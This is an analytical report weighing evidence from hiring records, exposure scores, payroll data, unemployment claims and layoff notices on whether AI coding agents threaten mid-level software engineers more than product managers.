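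None of the four studies tracks whether individual postings led to hires. Raymond and Dillon come closest because they have data on both postings and hires for the same firms. A year after a contract review, technical postings were down by 14% and quarterly technical hires by 7%, with no clear change in how long postings stayed open. Postings and hires moved in the same direction, though both estimates are imprecise. These results predate mid-2025, so they are little help in judging whether the extra listings on Indeed since then have led to hires.

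## Mid-level engineers and product managers compared

The posting and adoption studies sort engineers into two groups by experience, and none reports on product managers. The claim that agents threaten mid-level engineers more than product managers therefore needs other evidence. The argument for it starts from how engineers and product managers divide a piece of work.

Customers of an online shop, for example, sometimes move house before their orders arrive. A product manager reads the complaints, asks warehouse staff how late an address can change, and decides that customers may edit it until an hour before dispatch. She writes this up as a ticket, a short description of one change and the conditions it has to meet. A mid-level engineer picks up the ticket, finds the code that stores addresses, adds an edit screen, writes code to handle orders that have already shipped, writes tests, and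 sends the change for review.

An agent can now do most of the engineer's part, and the conditions in the ticket help it check whether it has finished. The product manager's part is harder to hand over because no test can confirm that one hour was a better limit than three, and the warehouse manager may have mentioned the real constraint only in passing.

### The Thoughtworks retreats

In February 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks brought senior engineers from large technology companies together in Utah to discuss how AI was affecting their profession. Fowler (2026), who works at Thoughtworks, says in *Fragments* that its staff wrote a summary of the discussions. The summary, *The future of software engineering* (2026), says that companies hired many developers to turn "pre-digested tickets" into working code, and that this work is disappearing. It also calls mid-level engineers "the real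 concern".

These two statements have different reasons behind them. The remark about tickets covers developers of every grade. The worry about mid-level engineers is that many of them joined during a decade-long hiring boom and may not have learned the fundamentals they now need. It doesn't apply to someone with five years' experience who understands how the whole system fits together, even if she has spent all five years on tickets. Participants thought the others, who make up the bulk of the industry, would be hard to retrain, and knew of no organisation that had managed it.

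At Thoughtworks' second retreat, held in Switzerland in June, participants this time saw the most acute strain among engineers with seven to ten years' experience, according to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026). Many of these engineers would hold senior titles, and they had spent a decade mastering skills at which models now often outperform them. Participants described emotional strain and did not report that this group was losing more jobs than others. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter whose author was at the Utah event, also lists a "quiet crisis" among mid-level engineers.

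These are the opinions of experienced people who spoke anonymously, and at least one of the opinions fits badly with what employers do. The February group thought juniors were more profitable than ever because AI tools shorten the time before a recruit contributes more than they cost. Payroll records and job advertisements show firms hiring fewer juniors, so either employers are making an expensive mistake or the group was wrong. The group could also be wrong about mid-level engineers.

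Participants at the Utah retreat did not conclude that product managers were safer, and none of them could define what product managers would do in future. One large technology company was researching whether the role needed a new name, and another was training all its product managers to work in developers' tools.

### The exposed part of a product manager's week

Product managers spend much of their time on work other than making decisions. Suppose one spends 15 hours a week talking to customers and settling priorities, 10 writing specifications and tickets, 8 analysing usage figures, and 7 keeping everybody informed. If AI halves the time the last three take, the same work needs 27.5 hours instead of 40, or 69% as much labour. For the team of 100 engineers, making coding four times faster cut the labour per unit of software to 70%. The product manager's hours are invented, but a modest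 speed-up across most of a job can save as much labour as a large speed-up in one part of it.

The ticket argument can also count against the product manager, whose job includes turning complaints into well-defined tickets. If an agent can go from a pile of complaints to a working edit screen, the firm doesn't need anyone to write the ticket.

Some coordination work may shrink because teams get smaller, even without any help from AI. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might have to agree on something, but a team of four has only six. In its *State of Talent Report* (2026), the investment firm SignalFire similarly argues that technology companies before 2022 needed so many product managers because they had hired large groups of juniors, and somebody had to break the work into pieces for them. A senior engineer who can complete a whole feature alone doesn't need the work divided as finely.

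The best argument for product managers comes from the June retreat. Participants said that developers' output had risen sharply, but the time from idea to release had not improved because teams were now waiting for decisions and clear specifications. In the O-ring model, that makes good decisions more valuable.

But the people making those decisions may not be product managers. Some companies represented in Utah expected developers to take over the everyday product decisions and leave product managers to set strategy. In one case that came up in several June sessions, work moved the other way, with a product manager and a designer building features by themselves with agents and leaving the engineer to clean up. The team was very productive, but its leaders called the arrangement "a disaster in the making" because it was weakening the habit of working together. Firms such as LinkedIn have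 gone further and merged the roles.

### Exposure scores by role

Exposure scores look like a neutral way to compare the two jobs. Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes, separated the exposed tasks that need only a chatbot (E1) from those that need extra software built on the model (E2). They then calculated three scores for each occupation from the shares of its tasks in the two groups:

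α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Singulariki's *Marketing Managers*, a page on an unofficial site that compiles occupational data, gives marketing managers scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, rounded to one decimal place. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, one in E1 and eight in E2, would get the same scores. Human raters gave the average occupation 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46. Marketing managers were therefore a little less exposed than average to a chatbot on its own but far more exposed to software built around one. Agents are software of that kind, so ζ is probably the more relevant score in late 2026.

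Marketing managers are relevant here because product managers have no occupation code of their own. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists "Product Manager", "Digital Product Manager" and "Technical Product Manager" as alternative titles for marketing managers. A product manager's official tasks therefore include choosing products to display at trade shows and conferring with lawyers about royalties. One task involves consulting developers on specifications, but its examples are design, colour and packaging.

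The official description of software developers is wrong in a different way, because it hardly mentions code. The task list on O*NET OnLine begins with analysing what users need, and a copy of the list, *Software Developers*, continues with conferring, consulting and coordinating. Crane and Soto had to set the list aside for this reason when they counted coders. An exposure score for "software developers" is therefore based partly on work that resembles a product manager's, and the "marketing managers" score used for product managers is based partly on work that few of them do.

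Eloundou and colleagues also compared exposure with the skills each occupation needs. Occupations that rely on programming and writing tended to be more exposed, and those that rely on critical thinking less so. This is bad news for engineers and for anyone who writes specifications, though critical thinking could protect people in either job. The human raters and GPT-4, which also scored the tasks, tended to have trouble with tasks where using AI would require several people to change their habits, such as meetings and negotiations. Those take up a good part of a product manager's week, so the scores are least reliable for the work that matters most to this comparison.

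The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Most of the raters had no experience of the occupations they were rating. Weighting every task equally gave barbers a fairly high score. The researchers also write that the analysis "would largely be invalidated" if jobs don't break down cleanly into tasks.

In a 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory tried to measure more closely what people do with AI. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and enough people already use Claude for it at work. A task that people hand over completely counts in full, and one they do together with Claude counts half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

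Suppose an engineer splits the week equally among agreeing requirements, designing, coding, testing and releasing. If people hand coding and testing to Claude, discuss designs with it and don't use it for the rest, the score is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5, or 50%. Suppose a product manager splits the week equally among customer conversations, setting priorities, writing specifications, analysing usage and reporting progress. If people write specifications and analyse usage with Claude, hand it the progress reports and don't use it for the rest, the score is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%.

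The real scores are for occupations that don't closely match either mid-level engineers or product managers. CBS News lists the ten highest scores, and the tenth is 47%, so any occupation not on the list scores 47% or less.

| Occupation | What it has in common with the two jobs | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | The coding in a mid-level engineer's job | 75% |
| Software developers | The mid-level engineer's official occupation | 47% or less |
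| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | A product manager's research on customers | 65% |
| Marketing managers | The product manager's official occupation | 47% or less |

A mid-level engineer who does little besides tickets resembles the programmer, and a product manager who mostly studies the market resembles the research analyst. The ten-point gap between them only slightly supports the claim, and it could easily disappear if a different occupation were a better match. There are also far fewer programmers than developers.

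The way people use AI supports the claim better. In the Claude conversations that Singulariki matched to marketing managers' tasks, people worked with the model in 63% of cases and handed the task over in 26%. In the payroll records, only the use of AI to automate tasks was associated with slower employment growth among young workers. If product managers use AI as marketing managers do, their pattern is the less worrying one. But the conversations come from people on Claude's free and individual paid plans, and the marketing manager category also includes brand managers and marketing directors.

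Observed exposure has so far had little connection with jobs for people past their mid-twenties. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. They found no such fall among workers over 25, who include nearly all mid-level engineers and product managers.

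In the official ten-year projections, growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. At that rate, an occupation with no exposure would grow only 4.5 points faster than programmers. The latest projections have developers growing 17.5 points faster than programmers, so exposure can account for only a small part of the difference between the two occupations, both of which involve writing code.

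### Two hiring records that disagree

The two most detailed records of hiring by job title seem to contradict each other. In *State of the tech job market*, a November edition of a newsletter popular with product managers, Rachitsky (2026) concludes that product managers seem to be benefiting most in the AI era. SignalFire reported in June that large technology companies have cut their hiring of product managers much more than their hiring of engineers.

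| | Rachitsky | SignalFire |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over 9,000 technology companies worldwide for openings; US hires | 12 large technology companies; start-ups counted separately |
| Compared with | Early 2023 for openings, 2021 for shares of hires | 2019 |
| Product managers | Openings up 56%; share of core-role hires up from 16% to 21% | Hires down 39%; at start-ups, up 2% |
| Engineers | Openings up 43% | Hires down 11%; at start-ups, up 7% |

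SignalFire's figures are at least consistent with each other. Total hiring at the 12 companies fell by 25% and engineering hires by 11%, which would raise engineers' share of hires from 46% to about 55%, as SignalFire reports.

The different starting years explain some of the conflict. Hiring rose sharply in 2021 and 2022 and fell sharply in early 2023, so a comparison with 2023 starts near the bottom. SignalFire's percentages imply that for every 100 product managers and 100 engineers companies hired in 2019, they now hire 61 and 89. If hiring had grown since early 2023 at the rates Rachitsky gives for openings, the 2023 figures would have been 39 and 62. Both records would then be right, because product manager hiring would have fallen much further than engineer hiring and then recovered faster.

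The difference in years can't explain everything, because Rachitsky's figures for hires also conflict with SignalFire's. SignalFire's data show that the number of product managers hired per engineer fell by 31% between 2019 and now (0.61 ÷ 0.89 = 0.69). In Rachitsky's data, product managers' share of hires rose by 31% after 2021 (21 ÷ 16 = 1.31). Since no other core role's share grew, the number of product managers hired per engineer must have risen by at least 31%. For both to be true of the same companies, that ratio would have had to fall by almost half between 2019 and 2021. That is hard to believe, because SignalFire itself describes companies accumulating product managers during the boom.

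Differences between the samples probably explain most of the remaining discrepancy. SignalFire's 12 companies include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had the largest product organisations to cut. At start-ups that had recently raised money from leading investors, SignalFire found hiring of product managers and engineers only five points apart. Rachitsky's hiring data come from Live Data Technologies, which tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals, so a dozen companies have much less effect on the results. A big fall at the largest firms is compatible with a rising share across the market if smaller firms kept hiring product managers.

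Product managers can make up a rising share of hires even as fewer of them are hired. If total hiring in the core roles fell by half, a share that rose from 16% to 21% would still leave product managers with about a third fewer hires. Rachitsky reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, down from 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and that hiring in every core role has been flat or falling in recent years. Product manager hiring held up best, so their apparent gain largely reflects a smaller decline than in other roles.

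Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while engineering hires have fallen by 17%, so there are now about 73% more openings for each hire. Rachitsky concludes that great engineers are getting harder to hire. Slower recruitment or speculative job ads would produce the same gap. So would geography, because the openings are counted worldwide and the hires only in the US. A company that moved its recruiting from Seattle to Hyderabad would have the same number of openings but fewer US hires.

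Engineering openings have also stalled. They grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and only 2.5% over the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. These figures are the most recent in either record, and they cover the months in which coding agents improved most. Openings would follow this pattern if agents had begun to reduce demand for engineers, but a general slowdown in technology hiring would look similar.

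### Hiring, headcount and grade

Neither record measures how many people are employed in each role. SignalFire puts annual turnover at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales staff and designers. A company with 1,000 people in a role needs 130 hires a year to replace leavers at 13% turnover and 90 at 9%. If turnover among product managers had dropped from 13% to 9%, hiring would have fallen by 31% even if no jobs were lost.

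One of SignalFire's figures does concern headcount. Each product manager at the large companies now supports 22% more engineers than in 2019, so there are about 18% fewer product managers per engineer. Some of that could come from growth in engineering. For example, a company that kept 100 product managers would match the figure if it had grown from 800 engineers in 2019 to 976 today. Either way, the ratio of product managers to engineers has fallen at these companies, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

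However, the claim is about mid-level engineers, and both records combine all grades. Mid-level engineers could have done worse than product managers while engineers as a whole did better only if senior hiring had grown enormously. Suppose a company hired 30 juniors, 50 mid-level engineers and 20 seniors in 2019, and now hires 89 engineers in total. SignalFire reports that large companies' entry-level hiring across all functions is down by about 65%, which would leave 10 or 11 juniors. If mid-level hiring had fallen by 39%, as product manager hiring did, the company would now be hiring 48 seniors, more than twice as many as before. If senior hiring had instead grown by half, to 30, mid-level hiring would be down by about 3%.

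SignalFire says that senior and staff engineers (staff is a grade above senior) make up a growing share of hires but gives no figure, so this calculation is inconclusive. A 39% fall in mid-level hiring looks unlikely unless the 2019 mix was very different. SignalFire also invests in start-ups, whose hiring looks healthier in its report than hiring at large companies, so it has some interest in what its data show.

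An engineer's specialism may matter as much as their grade. In SignalFire's data, the share of front-end engineers, who build the parts of a program that users see, has fallen by about 25% since ChatGPT's release, the steepest drop of any engineering specialism, while the share of machine-learning engineers has risen by 39%. SignalFire thinks generalists with AI tools are absorbing the front-end work. The edit screen in the online shop is front-end work, and is the part of the ticket that a product manager could most easily try to build alone.

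### Layoff notices by job title

US employers must notify state authorities before a mass layoff, and some notices list the affected job titles. Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Its notices are the most direct evidence that an employer has singled out mid-level engineers.

NDTV, citing CNBC's figures from the October notices, reports that Amazon cut more than 1,800 engineers. The cuts fell disproportionately on "software development engineer II", Amazon's mid-level grade. The notices also listed more than 500 product and programme managers, over 10% of the recorded cuts.

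Amazon's January round of layoffs looked similar. In Washington, Amazon's home state, a layoff notice covered 2,198 people, according to GeekWire, and software developers were the largest group. More than half of the cuts were in the core product and engineering organisations. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reports that all three grades of software development engineer were among the titles with the most cuts, followed by product and project managers.

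The January list also included many people on software and product teams with titles such as "Manager III" and "Senior Manager". Amazon said it was cutting layers and bureaucracy, and GeekWire thinks the titles support that explanation. Removing a layer of managers has little to do with whether a coding agent can turn tickets into code.

These counts can't show who was at greater risk, because a notice lists the people who are leaving but not those who stay. SignalFire reports that engineers were fewer than 30% of the people laid off at Block, the payments company, but a larger share of its workforce. Suppose Block had 1,000 employees, 400 of them engineers, and cut 200 people, 56 of them engineers. Engineers would be 28% of the cuts, but Block would have laid off only 14% of its engineers, compared with 24% of its other employees (144 of 600).

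In general, if a group makes up a share *c* of the cuts and a share *s* of the staff, its risk relative to everyone else's is

(c ÷ s) ÷ ((1 − c) ÷ (1 − s))

For the engineers in this example, that is (0.28 ÷ 0.40) ÷ (0.72 ÷ 0.60), or 0.58, so they were a little more than half as likely to be cut as their colleagues.

The same reasoning applies to Amazon, which in October cut about 3.6 engineers for every product or programme manager. If it employed 3.6 engineers for each of these managers, the two groups were equally likely to lose their jobs. If it employed eight, the managers were more than twice as likely to lose theirs, and if it employed two, engineers were almost twice as likely. The risk for product managers alone is even harder to work out, because the figure combines them with programme managers, who coordinate projects and do not decide what to build.

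The cuts can be compared with Amazon's Washington workforce as a whole. The October and January notices there covered 4,501 people, and GeekWire reports that Amazon has more than 50,000 corporate staff in the Seattle region, so the cuts were about 9% at most. The number who left was probably smaller, because anyone who found another job at Amazon before their leaving date stayed.

Testing the claim that Amazon's cuts disproportionately affected mid-level engineers requires knowing their share of the company's engineers, and that number is missing. Mid-level engineers are usually the largest group, so they will usually have the most cuts even when a company chooses whom to lay off at random.

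### The middle grades in Pave's data

Pave, a company that sells pay data to employers, has figures on engineers' grades from the records of more than 9,000 companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) uses a scale from P1 for beginners to P6. Between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of engineers in P1 and P2 fell from 22.9% to 16.7%, and the share in P5 and P6 rose from 9.1% to 11.6%. Pave doesn't chart P3 and P4, which it calls mid-career, but by subtraction their share rose from 68.0% to 71.7%.

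| Grade | Late 2023 | Third quarter of 2025 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (P1–P2) | 22.9% | 16.7% | −6.2 |
| Everyone else, mostly P3–P4 | 68.0% | 71.7% | +3.7 |
| Senior (P5–P6) | 9.1% | 11.6% | +2.5 |

Mid-level engineers' share rose by more percentage points than that of the most senior engineers, though it grew more slowly relative to its starting size. If agents had been driving mid-level engineers out of these companies, their share should have fallen. The increase agrees with the payroll records, in which workers aged 26 to 34 in exposed occupations lost much less ground than beginners.

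The number of mid-level engineers could have fallen even as their share grew, but only if the total number of engineers fell by more than 5% (68.0 ÷ 71.7 = 0.95). Pave doesn't publish the total, but the companies that supplied data throughout the previous two years hired 9% more engineers in 2025 than in 2024. That conflicts with Rachitsky's figures, in which US engineering hires have fallen every year since 2022. Pave's comparison leaves out companies that closed or stopped supplying data, which were probably doing worse than the others.

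The gain in the middle also doesn't show that companies wanted to recruit more mid-level engineers, because promotions alone could produce it. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, of whom 229 are junior, 680 mid-level and 91 senior. Over two years, nobody joins or leaves, and the company promotes 62 juniors to the middle grades and 25 mid-level engineers to the senior ones. It ends with 167 juniors, 717 mid-level engineers and 116 seniors, which matches Pave's percentages exactly.

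Real companies also hire and lose people, but at least part of the change is probably due to firms promoting juniors without replacing them. This effect would fade, because the juniors hired during the boom are moving up now and fewer beginners are behind them. Firms will eventually have fewer people to promote into the middle grades, whatever agents can do by then.

Pave's middle group is also very broad, covering seven in ten engineers, from those just past junior level to those many companies would call senior. If firms were replacing P3 engineers with P4 engineers one for one, the group's combined share would not change.

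## What happens to the individual workers

Grade shares like Pave's can't show whether a company's engineers are still the same people. Danish tax authorities record every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month, so researchers there can follow individual workers through promotions, changes of employer and periods without work.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked those records to a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The survey asked people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, whether they used AI chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged it. The paper follows workers until December 2024 and replaces an earlier version called *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

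Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Suppose non-users' average pay rose from 100 to 106 and users' pay from 109 to 115.5. Users are still 9% ahead, so chatbots have added nothing. Humlum and Vestergaard make this comparison with the regression

Y = α + λ·X + β·A + ε

where Y is a person's earnings in a given month, α captures everything about the person that doesn't change, X is their occupation, age, gender and experience in 2022, and A is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for others. They estimate λ and β separately for each month, so β is the change in the gap between users and non-users since November 2022.

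The estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and hours are close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved over an hour a day. Among users, 98% said chatbots had not affected their earnings, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the paper by the research institute RFBerlin.

Software developers showed no significant change in earnings either, though the estimate for any single occupation is less precise. This is more surprising for developers than for teachers, because Danish developers negotiate their pay individually, while collective agreements set teachers' pay. Developers, along with marketing staff, also reported the largest time savings.

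The work did change. Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks, and some took on tasks that had not existed before. Developers, for example, described tuning coding assistants with examples from their own projects. For these workers, coding automation meant task recomposition, at least until the end of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

But the survey is poorly suited to finding people who lost their jobs, because everyone in it worked in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. A developer laid off in 2023 who was driving a taxi a year later couldn't be included. Humlum and Vestergaard partly fill this gap with records of everyone at the surveyed workplaces, including people who had left. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired, lost and employed people at much the same rates as the others. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it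 did in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots didn't drive the fall.

Raymond and Dillon, by contrast, found that firms hired fewer junior software engineers after buying Copilot. Both results could be right. An employer that encourages employees to use chatbots hasn't necessarily bought a coding tool, and Danish firms may have reacted differently from the large companies in the Copilot study.

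Like the Copilot study, the Danish comparison can't detect a change that affects every firm, such as managers everywhere hiring fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this, but argue that firms adopting AI could affect other firms much only if their own employment or pay changed, and neither did. That is a good argument about competition between firms, but it doesn't cover managers who hire less because of what they expect AI to do.

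Chatbot use was linked to one outcome, changing occupation. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their latest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, roughly as if four more in every hundred had changed occupation. The link was strongest in IT support. Chatbots may have helped people move into new kinds of work, or people new to an occupation may have found chatbots more useful.

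AI users who switched occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Many people change jobs to earn more, and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed put, so the gap doesn't measure AI's effect on earnings. Moving to a better-paid occupation accounts for only about three of the 12 points.

### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment claims cover the people the Danish survey was likely to miss. Californians who claim unemployment insurance pick their old occupation from a list. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) scored those occupations for AI exposure and counted the claims each month. Their high-exposure group is the top quarter of scores, which includes software developers and customer service representatives.

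Statewide, the researchers found no surge in claims from highly exposed workers up to May 2026. That group made 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, but they found no statistically significant increase. Even a real increase wouldn't necessarily mean more risk for each worker, because if exposed occupations grow from 28% to 30% of all jobs, their share of claims should rise by about as much.

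Graduates were an exception. Claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and were still elevated in May 2026, while claims from workers with low exposure did not change noticeably. Claims from exposed workers also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology-heavy industries. Software workers are concentrated in all three groups, but the high-exposure category is too broad to show how many claimants were developers.

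Hyman and colleagues treat this as an early warning and don't attribute it to AI alone, since technology companies were also reversing their hiring from the remote-work boom. As a check, they looked at the layoffs most plausibly linked to AI and found that claims from highly exposed workers jumped after those layoffs were announced. This confirms that the claims pick up layoffs of exposed workers, whatever the cause.

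The rise in graduates' claims doesn't contradict the payroll finding that separations didn't rise, because separations include resignations, and a fall in resignations could offset a rise in layoffs. The payroll finding was also about young workers, whereas the Californian graduates may be of any age.

Unemployment claims probably miss many developers who find work quickly. California pays unemployed workers half of their previous wage, up to $450 a week, for at most 26 weeks. A developer on the US median salary of $135,980 earned about $2,600 a week, so the benefit replaces 17% of that. Someone who expects to start a new job next month may not bother to apply.

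The California Policy Lab, where Hyman and colleagues work, updates the figures every month. In an update after the June report, its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* put the three-month average of high-exposure unemployment claims at about 64,500, down 2%, with exposure measured by how people use Claude. The update showed no sign of a late surge in claims as agents spread.

### Where displaced workers go

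An unemployment claim marks the start of someone's unemployment but doesn't record their next job. The main American source on what job people find next is a survey the government runs every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) covers people who lost a job between January 2023 and December 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, there wasn't enough work, or the employer abolished their position. Of these 7.4 million people, 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years.

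The survey has no figure for software workers. The narrowest occupational group that includes them is "professional and related", which also contains nurses, teachers and lawyers. The table shows what people who had held their jobs for three years or more were doing in January 2026.

| Lost job was in | People | In work | Unemployed | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any occupation or industry | 3,324,000 | 66.1% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
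| Professional and related occupations | 629,000 | 65.1% | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| Information industry | 108,000 | 76.8% | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| Professional and technical services | 389,000 | 59.4% | 31.0% | 9.6% |

Displaced workers fared differently in the two industries that employ many developers. Those from the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and telephone companies, did better than average. Nearly a third of those from professional and technical services, which includes IT contractors, law firms and accounting firms, were unemployed. Because these figures also cover workers who aren't developers, displaced developers could be doing well, badly, or well at publishers and badly at contractors.

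The survey's sample is too small to settle this. The 7.4 million displaced workers equal about 4.6% of the 163 million Americans who had jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. If the 2.15 million software and web workers lost jobs at the same rate, about 98,000 did. The survey reaches roughly one worker in 2,500, so it would include about 40 of them, and only about 17 who had held the job for three years. Those 17 would represent about 44,000 people, and the bureau doesn't publish percentages for groups smaller than 75,000.

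The survey also records everyone's situation on one date, so someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another, while someone who lost one in December 2025 had a month. The 18.3% who were unemployed therefore include both people who had struggled to find work for a long time and people who had barely started looking.

Of all displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much in the new job as in the old one, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. In professional and business services, the wider sector that includes IT contractors, the share works out at 57%, based on about 70 respondents. These figures exclude people who could find only part-time work, about a tenth of those who had lost full-time jobs and were working again. They also don't account for the raises people would have received if they had stayed in their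 old jobs.

Evidence on how long laid-off software workers search for work is weaker still. Human Resources Director's *Is California a preview of what AI does* puts the median search for a laid-off technology worker at 3.2 months in 2024 and 4.7 months in 2026, but it gives no source, and "technology worker" could include a recruiter or a salesperson. For all job seekers, QOSHE's *Long-term unemployment affects 1 in 4 U.S. job seekers* (2026), a repost of a magazine article, gives an average of more than 23 weeks, or over five months. A few very long searches can raise an average but hardly affect a median, so we can't conclude from these figures that technology workers find jobs faster.

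No current figure shows how many displaced developers leave the occupation. The closest evidence is from a 1998 survey and covers professionals in general. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced professional workers most likely to return to same occupation* (1999) reports that professionals who had found new jobs were more likely than other workers to be back in their old line of work. Companies that compile online profiles could trace laid-off engineers to their next jobs, but Rachitsky and SignalFire used such data to count hires by role instead.

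### Moving people inside the firm

Some displaced workers don't appear in these statistics because their employer finds them other work. When Amazon announced corporate cuts in October 2025, it gave most affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. The layoff notices don't show how many found one, because Amazon filed them before the 90 days ended.

A window like this can help only as many people keep their jobs as there are suitable vacancies. Suppose a company has 100,000 employees, 10% leave every year, and it cuts 9,000 jobs. About 2,500 people would leave in 90 days. If the company filled all those posts with people it was about to dismiss, 28% of the 9,000 could stay. The real share would be lower, because a company that is cutting jobs leaves some posts empty and many of the rest need different skills.

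*ServiceNow Layoffs 2026* (Carter, 2026) reports that ServiceNow, which sells software for running companies' IT and office services, abolished its quality engineering function in April 2026. Quality engineers write the automated tests that catch faults before customers do. The company reportedly let several hundred of them choose between becoming software developers and taking severance pay, but did not offer that choice to most managers and senior leads in the function.

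This account may be unreliable because it rests on posts by anonymous employees, and Carter is a recruiter whose firm earns fees by placing people with ServiceNow skills. Carter does not say how many engineers accepted.

If the account is right, the offer is a rare example of a firm converting staff from one software job to another. It would also reverse the usual pattern by seniority, since senior people lost their jobs while the engineers below them could stay.

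Carter thinks experienced quality engineers who already know ServiceNow's platform need four to eight weeks to become productive developers on it, and advises employers to test mid-level candidates' scripting skills first. Within six weeks, Carter's firm placed three of the engineers who left. Two of them had more than eight years' experience, and both started on less than their previous pay data suggested they were worth.

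ServiceNow was supposed to shrink mostly by not replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Bill McDermott, said the company would begin 2027 with the same headcount as at the start of 2026, even after buying the security firm Armis, which had about 950 staff. Carter estimates that 12–15% of ServiceNow's 27,000 employees leave each year and concludes that 3,300 to 4,000 posts will go unfilled. But if 950 people join through the purchase, keeping headcount flat means leaving only about 950 posts empty and hiring 2,300 to 3,100 people to fill the rest. Those hires need not have the same skills as the people who left.

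### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, including 178,450 by technology companies (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They cited AI as the reason for 142,393 cuts, or 21%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). International Business Times reports that employers attributed 54,836 cuts to AI in all of 2025.

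None of these is a count of software workers. The monthly AI figures also vary too much to track what the technology can do. They reached a record 38,579 in May, fell to 1,265 in October and rose to 20,992 in November, so a few large announcements can determine a month's total.

Technology firms announced only 6,949 job cuts for any reason in November, so at least 14,000 of that month's AI cuts, or two thirds, came from other industries. Procter & Gamble had said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan for its factories and warehouses may therefore account for much of the month's AI total.

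That example also shows a timing problem. CME Group (2026) warns that the Challenger count doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones. A job that disappears in 2029 because someone retires can appear in the 2026 figures as an AI layoff.

The label can also mean that a company moved a job's budget to AI without AI taking over its tasks. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. A company that dismisses 500 engineers to pay for data centres could truthfully say AI was the reason, even if no agent can do their work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which is whether a plan citing AI names the work that AI changes.

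From 2023 to 2025, employers attributed about 72,000 announced job cuts to AI, equal to about 1% of the 7.4 million job losses in the government survey. Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role, and some hiring managers have admitted doing so, but the count can also miss jobs that AI did eliminate, because most job losses are never announced.

### Telephone operators and ageing skills

Two earlier cases help in judging how long harm to individuals might last. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies American telephone operators, who connected calls by hand in what was one of the most common jobs for young women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of its network. It did this city by city, so the researchers could compare cities that changed early with those that changed late.

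Automatic telephone switches eliminated most operators' jobs, but young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have work as before, because secretarial and service jobs grew. Feigenbaum and Gross used linked census records to follow the women already working as operators, and found that ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

Software has so far shown nearly the opposite pattern, with incumbents mostly keeping their jobs and entrants finding fewer openings. The pace of automation probably explains part of the difference. Once a city's exchange switched to dialling, operators were no longer needed to connect the calls, whereas agents have taken over coding gradually, so firms can adjust by hiring less. But the operators' losses were visible after a decade, and the Danish records follow chatbot users for only two years. If agents become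 good enough for a firm to remove a whole function at once, as ServiceNow reportedly did, today's engineers could face similar losses.

The later cohorts of young women found other work because other occupations were growing. This offers some hope to graduates who can't get into software, because young people's employment in less exposed jobs has also grown since 2022, according to ADP payroll data. For someone with a computer science degree, those jobs probably don't pay as well as software.

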